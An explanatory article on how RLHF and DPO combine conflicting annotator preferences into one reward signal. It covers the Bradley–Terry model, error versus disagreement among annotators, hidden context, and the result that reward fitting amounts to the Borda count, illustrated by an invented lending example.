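# How Conflicting Human Preferences Are Combined into One Reward Signal for Language Models

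## How annotators' comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Annotators see two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each pair of prompt and response a single number, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which people recognise easily but nobody can put into a formula.

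Annotators do not always see the same qualities in a response. One may find an answer tactful while another finds it evasive, but a reward signal that gives each response a single number can rank the responses in only one order. The training process therefore combines the annotators' conflicting preferences into one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that treats this step as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

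The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. About an hour of this feedback taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build InstructGPT, and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in much the same way.

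### Collecting the comparisons

A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, then continued with unrelated sentences about other politicians, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first train the model on example answers written by people until it reliably answers prompts. The result is called the base policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and "base" means that the model has not yet been optimised against a reward.

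For a prompt x, the developer samples two or more responses from the model and shows them to an annotator. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts at this stage, many of them from its own customers. To save time, it showed each annotator four to nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. It then split each ranking into all possible pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36.

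Annotators are asked to compare responses, although a score out of ten would carry more information. In their early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. However, comparisons don't record strength of feeling, so an annotator who slightly prefers one response gives the same answer as one who finds the other response appalling.

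The developer then pools the choices into one dataset. Each entry is a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) containing the prompt, the response the annotator chose, and the response they rejected. The triple doesn't identify the annotator. When two annotators disagree, their triples contradict each other. This is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also acknowledged that the choices came from "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

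With enough annotators, the pool can be described by a set of proportions. For a given prompt, the preference probability P(y over y') is the share of the annotator population that prefers response y to response y'. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only these shares as input from people.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from shares to a score for each response, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Under it, the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

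P(y over y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and no finite lead gives 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

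Since only differences between rewards matter, a developer can add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt without changing any prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The formula also ties the comparisons to one another. If 60% of annotators prefer y to y', and 60% prefer y' to a third response, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The formula then implies odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, for y against the third response. Real annotators' preferences may not match that figure.

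The formula treats a given split in annotators' choices the same way whether individual annotators waver or two groups hold settled, opposing views. It is usually read as assuming that r measures how good a response really is and that annotators report it with random error. Christiano and colleagues even built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts its parameters to make the following quantity, the logistic loss, as small as possible:

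L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])), summed over all triples (x, y⁺, y⁻) in the pool

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice, so minimising the sum finds the rewards under which the whole pool of choices is most likely. The term is about 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 lower.

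Contradictory triples favor opposite changes to the rewards, and the loss is smallest where their effects balance. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair, and 60 prefer y while 40 prefer y'. If d is the reward of y minus the reward of y', the loss is 60 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 40 log(1 + e^d). It is smallest at d = log(60/40), about 0.41, where the model's predicted probability that y is preferred is exactly 60%. The reward model can therefore reproduce the vote between two responses, but with three or more there may be no set of rewards that reproduces every vote share, and minimizing the loss then gives a compromise among them.

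Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. Developers need this because training a policy takes far more judgments than they could buy from people.

### Optimising the policy

In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the base policy, the goal is to find the π that maximises

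E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses over the training prompts. The second term penalizes the policy for differing from the base policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over prompts. For one prompt, this divergence is the sum over responses of π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move further apart.

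One reason Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is that the reward model learned from text like the base policy's, so its scores become unreliable on text that is very different. The penalty also keeps the responses varied. In their style tasks, it kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities the annotators were not judging.

β is the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the penalty and pushes the model harder towards high reward. Halpern and colleagues use this convention. Many other works, including Lambert's textbook and the papers on InstructGPT and GPT-2, multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one and a larger value means a stronger penalty.

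If training could reach the exact maximum, with no limits from the network or the algorithm, the result would have a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The formula for π* multiplies each response's base probability by exp(β × reward) and divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why π* is optimal. For a single prompt, the objective becomes (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

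How often the finished model gives a response depends on the response's probability under the base policy and on its reward. Suppose the base policy produces y twice as often as y', but the reward for y' is higher by 1. At β = 0.5, the optimisation multiplies the odds in favour of y' by 1.65, so y remains more common. At β = 1, the factor is 2.72, and y' becomes more common.

### Direct preference optimisation

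Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the closed form works in both directions. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy can stand in for the reward function that it would be best for:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), which involves a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model uses nothing else. Substituting this expression into the logistic loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

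L(π) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(1/β) [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]))

The developer minimises this over the language model's own parameters, on the same triples as before, with no reinforcement learning. The policy still defines a reward, which is, up to a constant for each prompt, 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the base policy. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat PPO-based training with much less computation.

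The change has a limited effect on how conflicting preferences are combined, because the loss still uses the Bradley–Terry assumption. Contradictory comparisons now influence the policy's probabilities directly instead of influencing a reward score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both methods produce the same policy.

### Human comparisons in current training

In 2022, this procedure made up nearly all of a model's training after pretraining. Lambert now describes it as one part of a larger process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and code. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response) as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers cannot be checked.

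Many of the comparisons now come from other AI models. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. He also thinks AI comparisons have not completely replaced human ones, and reports that companies regard their human data as a substantial advantage over competitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. The exact proportions of human and AI comparisons are hard to find. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they carry it out.

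Using an AI judge changes the source of P(y over y') but not the later steps, and it doesn't remove the disagreement between people. In one common version, which Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, the judge compares responses using written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that the list of principles comes from combining people's views, and that someone must still decide what happens when two principles conflict.

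### The lending example

A small invented case shows what the procedure has to settle. A user asks a language model whether to lend money to a sibling who is already in debt. There are three candidate responses:

- A, a direct recommendation
- B, a balanced overview of the considerations on each side
- C, a refusal to advise

One hundred annotators judge them. Sixty think that someone who asks for advice should get some, and they rank A over B over C. The other forty think a machine has no business issuing verdicts on a family's affairs. They like the overview best and would take even a refusal over a recommendation, so they rank B over C over A. Every annotator is sincere, careful and perfectly consistent. Counting heads for each pair gives the preference probabilities:

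| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 40% |
| A or C | 60% | 40% |
| B or C | 100% | 0% |

No three rewards can reproduce this table under the Bradley–Terry model. Even if the annotators had preferred B to C only 99% of the time, the odds would be 99 to 1. Since A is ahead of B at 1.5 to 1, the model would then require a preference of more than 99% for A over C, but the actual figure is 60%. The fitted rewards must therefore mismatch at least one of the three percentages, and where the mismatch falls affects which response the finished model learns to favour.

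A is the first choice of 60 annotators, so it beats both B and C by majority vote, but it is the last choice of the other 40. B loses to A, but it is nobody's last choice because all 100 annotators prefer it to C. Should A or B get the higher reward?

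## Error or disagreement: two readings of a conflicting label

The answer depends on why the 40 annotators put A last. They may have misjudged a response that is the best of the three, or they may have judged it correctly by their own standards and want something different from the other 60. The dataset holds only their choices, so it looks the same either way.

On the estimation reading, each prompt has one true reward function r*, the same for everybody, and an annotator's choice is an attempt to report it. Annotator i prefers y to y' whenever

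r*(x, y) + eᵢ(y) > r*(x, y') + eᵢ(y')

where the e terms are that annotator's errors. Training aims to recover r*. If the errors are independent and follow a particular curve, the Gumbel distribution, the preference probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, points out that fitting a model of this kind implies that people "share a common, unobservable ground truth".

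On the aggregation reading, each annotator has their own reward function, rᵢ, and prefers y to y' whenever rᵢ(x, y) > rᵢ(x, y'). P(y over y') is the share of the population for whom this holds. There is no r* to recover, so the fitting procedure determines whose preferences prevail. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) divide reward modelling into predicting preferences about new responses and combining preferences that conflict. They argue that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with prediction.

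The reading affects how a developer should handle a 60–40 split. If the minority is mistaken, more labels will make the right answer clearer, and the developer can discard the minority's labels. Halpern and colleagues report that prominent systems do this, reducing several annotators' labels to a majority vote before training and treating the rest as noise. If the minority wants something else, more labels only measure the split more precisely, and a majority vote discards the preferences of the other 40 percent.

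Asking the same annotators again on another day would help to tell error from disagreement, because settled preferences would mostly stay the same while random slips would not. But a settled misconception would also stay the same, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal every error.

The estimation reading also fits a kind of project that Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, in which annotators extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for. The right answer is then whatever the developer would have said, so an annotator who gives a different one has made an error by definition.

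### When pooling improves accuracy

The argument for pooling fallible judgments goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Each judge chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. If the judges err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority's probability of being right rises towards one as the number of judges grows. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. This happens because independent errors tend to cancel, leaving the judges' slight shared tendency to choose the right answer.

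Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) saw some of this effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where annotators compared summaries. Single annotators matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three annotators matched 77%. The theorem would have predicted 81% if the researchers had always been right and the annotators' errors were independent. But the researchers were an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

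Condorcet's premises are easiest to defend on a factual question, such as when one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and another names Sydney. The question has a correct answer, but annotators may still do worse than chance because Sydney is a common mistake. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did not expect Anthropic's crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

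Independence is harder to get. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence or been taught the same error. At OpenAI, the InstructGPT contractors worked from the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues also report that most comparisons had only one annotator, so any pooling of judgments happened inside the reward model, across different prompts. In Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

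The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies a tension between the two premises, that judges err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. To make errors independent, we have to hold fixed whatever the judges have in common, such as a piece of misleading evidence. But when the evidence is misleading, most judges are probably wrong. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible and defends the weaker one that larger groups tend to do better.

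On a matter of taste, there is no shared truth for annotators to identify. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Annotators disagreed about which of two poems was better. Neither preference is a mistake, so it makes no sense to ask whether annotators are right more than half the time. A developer could instead ask which poem most people prefer, which does have an answer. Annotators would then need to be representative but would need no special skill. Coyne adds that the developer should keep the percentages in this case, because they estimate the spread of opinion, which is what the developer wants to measure.

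The lending example is partly a moral question, and philosophers dispute whether such questions have true answers. Even if they do, a developer would need another way of finding the answers to check that annotators beat chance. It is also doubtful that annotators judge independently, since people who grew up in the same country or religion owe many of their moral views to the same causes. A large pool of similar annotators could then make a shared prejudice look like strong evidence.

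### How often annotators disagree, and why

Early projects usually reported a single agreement rate, which would be 50% if annotators guessed. InstructGPT's training annotators, whom OpenAI had chosen partly for their agreement with its researchers, agreed with one another 73% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed slightly more often, at 77%. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

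A 73% agreement rate between annotators could reflect either error or disagreement. Two annotators would agree that often if each independently found the right answer 84% of the time, or if the whole population were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided by taste on the rest. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check on quality when annotators are judging facts or standing in for the developer, but not when they represent a population whose members differ.

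Some disagreement comes from the question annotators have to answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) got 61.7% agreement when they asked crowdworkers for one overall preference. Agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when the workers judged each separately. An overall preference requires weighing the two against each other, and different workers probably weigh them differently. Agreement also depends on the kind of task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, four annotators judged each pair. Agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories.

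To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose public versions had contained only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

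They then read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
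| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to the estimation reading, because one annotator may have noticed an error that another missed. Most of the other rows look like differences in what people want. An ambiguous request falls in between, because two annotators may have the same tastes but guess differently at what the user meant.

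These figures are good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but they are rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 examples, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some apparent preferences may also be mistakes. An annotator who picks the longer answer might like detail, or might assume without reading closely that a long answer is thorough.

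*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, treats low agreement as a sign of error. Its researchers had 468 online workers rate 900 responses, about five ratings each. A typical worker agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). Where the two differed, the researchers tended to side with the model and suspected that the workers lacked knowledge or time. They may be right, but a judge with no strong tastes of its own would also agree with the average more closely than individual workers do, even if every worker had rated with care.

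Disagreement is easier to find among a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Nearly all of them thought it important that a model be factual and fluent. When asked whether it should reflect their own values, they gave answers across the whole scale, averaging 54 out of 100. Some differences persisted when the prompt was the same. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked, in effect, whether God exists, and they differed in which answers they liked. Among the American participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite of the roughly four on offer.

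PRISM probably overstates the disagreement in everyday use, because its researchers encouraged people to raise values and controversial subjects. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, instead used everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and writing help. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Every country had substantial numbers of people at both ends of both of the study's value scales, so training a separate model for each country would leave much of the disagreement in place. Part of the spread must be due to chance, since each person's position is estimated from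 only a few choices.

The same study gives a reason to think that ordinary datasets understate disagreement. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response at the traditional end of one scale, or none at the equivalent end of the other, so annotators had no chance to disagree about such responses. To collect more varied data, the researchers asked a model to write four responses with different values, and gathered 233,319 comparisons this way. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, enough to estimate vote shares as well as the winner.

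### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses one concept, hidden context, to account for both errors and differences of opinion. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input. It includes who the annotator is, the criterion they had in mind, a fact they knew that was missing from the model's input, and a momentary lapse of attention.

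Let z be the hidden context and u(y, z) the value of response y in that context. The preference probability P(y over y') is the probability, over random draws of z, that u(y, z) is greater than u(y', z), with ties counting as half. This is the estimation reading if z is a random slip, and the aggregation reading if z is the annotator's identity.

The framework makes it possible to say when a developer can safely ignore the difference. Let ū(y) be the average value of y over all contexts, and let ε(y) = u(y, z) − ū(y) be the deviation from that average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, the fitted rewards put the responses in the same order as their average values. (They also assume that small differences between deviations can occur, which rules out some odd cases.)

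Response y beats y' whenever ε(y') − ε(y) is less than ū(y) − ū(y'). If all deviations have the same distribution, the chance of this depends only on the gap in average value, and in the same way for every pair. A response with a higher average value therefore does at least as well against every competitor, and better against some, so it gets a higher reward. The proof holds wherever the deviations come from, so treating sincere differences of opinion as noise preserves this ordering, provided that opinions vary equally about every response and that an annotator's view of one response tells us nothing about their view of another.

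The lending example violates the condition. All 100 annotators prefer B to C, so under the condition B's average value must exceed C's by too much for any deviation to overturn. Sixty prefer A to B, so A's average value must be higher than B's and even further above C's. All 100 annotators should then prefer A to C, but only 60 do. Opinions about A vary far more than opinions about B or C, as one would expect when one group welcomes a response and another objects to it. When the condition fails, the fitted rewards may no longer follow average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they follow a voting rule instead, which the next section describes.

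### Predicting a spread of values

As a way to detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning. Their model predicts a range of values for each response where a standard reward model predicts one number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation σ(y). The loss for a comparison in which the annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻ is

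−log Φ( (μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(σ(y⁺)² + σ(y⁻)²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second, categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. Both versions learn from the same anonymous triples as an ordinary reward model. The spread represents hidden context, so it need not shrink to zero however much data the developer collects.

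The extra number lets the model fit votes that the Bradley–Terry model can't. In the lending example, suitable values are a mean of 0 for B and −1 for C, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a mean of 25 for A with a standard deviation of 100. The formula then predicts that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and practically everyone prefers B to C, which matches the table.

Someone must still decide how to rank the responses from these ranges. A ranks first by mean. A cautious developer might instead rank them by a low point in each range, such as the value a response exceeds 99% of the time. That value is about −208 for A, −0.2 for B and −1.2 for C, so A ranks last, behind even the refusal. Choosing between these rankings means deciding how much weight to give the people who like a response least, which the comparisons don't determine.

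Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data, where the hidden context was known. Crowdworkers had labelled one part of the data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers combined the two parts and withheld from the model which criterion applied to each comparison. They then measured explained variance, the share of all the predicted variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means:

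r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[σ(y)²])

A low r² suggests strong hidden context. The normal version of the model gave 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave lower figures throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so an r² value means little unless it is compared with values for other datasets under the same version.

The researchers also tested whether the predicted spread could make a reward model safer. They counted how often each model scored a harmful response higher than a safe response to the same prompt, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. To check that the models remained useful, they measured how often each agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

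| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, which penalises a response that is valuable by one criterion and bad by the other. Predicting a range did not help by itself. When responses were ranked by their mean score, the categorical model preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The cautious ranking did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness, which was two percentage points below the standard model's under either ranking. The normal version improved less. Its rate of preferring the harmful response fell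 from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a language model against them.

A dataset with two labelling criteria is an unusually clean case of hidden context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested the normal version on divisive pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where disagreement has more mixed causes. Given one divisive pair and one on which annotators agreed, it identified the divisive pair 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, when guessing would give 50%. It predicted which response annotators preferred only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65–68% for standard Bradley–Terry models. A revised version also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, and allowed for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. It predicted preferences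 as well as the standard models and identified the divisive pair 62% and 58% of the time. The standard models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying the divisive pair, so a narrow gap between two rewards did not indicate that people disagreed.

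## The voting rule inside the reward model

In the lending example, an ordinary reward model ranks B above A, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A. This is because fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons has the same effect as applying the Borda count, a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. With three responses, an annotator's first choice earns two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. The 60 annotators who rank the responses A, B, C give 120 points to A and 60 to B. The 40 who rank them B, C, A give 80 points to B and 40 to C. The totals are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C.

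Each point records that one annotator prefers a response to one competitor, so we can calculate the totals from the preference probabilities without seeing the rankings. Dividing each total by 200, the most points a response could earn, gives Borda scores of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor.

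### The theorem and its proof

The theorem relies on two idealised assumptions. The first is that the developer knows P(y over y') exactly for every pair of candidate responses to a prompt, as if there were unlimited annotators. The second is that fitting can raise or lower each response's reward without changing any other. Real training has far fewer comparisons, and a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so the result can fail in practice.

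Let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. The Borda score of y is then

Borda(y) = E[P(y over z)], averaged over draws of z from D

with a tie counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under the two idealisations, the fitted reward of y is higher than that of y' exactly when Borda(y) is higher than Borda(y'). It makes no difference whether the annotators disagree because of error, taste or some other hidden context.

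Halpern and colleagues give a proof that takes only a few lines. For one prompt, the logistic loss becomes

L(r) = −E[P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))], averaged over independent draws of y and z from D

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For the reward of y, the derivative is

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

where D(y) is the probability of drawing y and the average runs over z. Inside the brackets is the share of annotators that the model predicts will prefer y to z, minus the share that actually does. Setting the average to zero gives

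Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The fitted model may therefore be wrong about every pair, but its errors cancel for each response, so the predicted average share equals the real one.

Now let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))], the average share that a response with reward t would win. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because the logistic function does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

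The proof holds even if annotators' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it does depend on the logistic curve. With a different S-shaped curve, errors on some pairs would count more than errors on others, and the two averages would not generally match.

The loss may have no minimum if one response wins every vote, because raising its reward always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², which keeps all the rewards finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, the Borda score equals the predicted average share plus λr(y). Both terms rise with r(y), so the order of the responses stays the same if the developer samples them equally often.

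Ernst Zermelo published the matching of averages in 1929, in a paper on calculating the results of tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the link to RLHF, and credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

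They also checked it on synthetic data. Each response had a position between 0 and 1, and a coin toss supplied the hidden context. A response below 0.8 was worth its position on either result. A response at 0.8 or above was worth twice its position on heads and nothing on tails. Every response was therefore worth its position on average, which made the response at 1 the best. But that response has a Borda score of only 0.55, because half the time it loses to everything below 0.8. A response just under 0.8 scores about 0.9. The rewards they learned from comparisons closely followed the Borda scores, even where those differed from the average values.

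### The fitted rewards in the lending example

Suppose the developer samples A, B and C equally often. Only differences between rewards matter, so C's reward can be zero. Solving the equations above then gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model's predictions differ from the votes on every pair:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
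| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

All three errors are about 18 percentage points. Each of the three responses appears in two comparisons, and its two errors must cancel, so the model underrates A against B and overrates it against C by the same amount. The fitting process doesn't prioritize the order of A and B over the other pairs, and it gets that order wrong.

Optimisation most favours, relative to the base policy, the responses with the highest rewards, and therefore the highest Borda scores. At β = 1, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 1.36. Direct preference optimisation gives the same policy if data are unlimited, so it applies Borda's rule too. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

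Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which changes the voting rule. A now beats both B and C 100–0. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. A comes first, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same as before.

### The case for and against Borda's rule

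Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda score of a response y as an average across annotators. Each annotator contributes the proportion of sampled responses that they value less than y, with ties counted as half. If two annotators both rank a response last, they therefore lower its score equally, even if one finds it appalling and the other finds it only slightly worse than the rest.

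A response does well on this measure if most people rank it fairly high. Halpern and colleagues say that the rule rewards breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and that it tends to pick compromises and rank polarising responses lower. The usual defence of the rule is that when one model has to serve everyone, a response that all 100 annotators find acceptable may be better than one that 60 like best and 40 like least.

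This protection for the minority is limited, however. Suppose that n annotators in the lending example rank A over B over C, and the remaining 100 − n rank B over C over A. A earns 2n points and B earns 200 − n, so A wins once n reaches 67, even though the other 33 annotators rank it last. Borda's rule does not give a minority a veto, although in this example it gives them more influence than a head-to-head vote does.

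The economist Eric Maskin has defended the Borda count on different grounds, starting from Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for ranking three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin thinks this is too strict, since it stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel. He proposes a weaker condition that lets the group's ranking also depend on how many candidates each voter places between the two (Gendler, 2024, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*). He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with Arrow's others, some standard requirements for majority voting and a mild consistency condition.

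In the lending example, 60 annotators rank A directly above B, while 40 rank B above the refusal and the refusal above A. Borda's rule gives A one point for each of the 60 and B two points for each of the 40, so B wins 80 to 60, which is its lead of 20. On Maskin's view, the 40 have given some evidence that they care more, and the rule should count that evidence.

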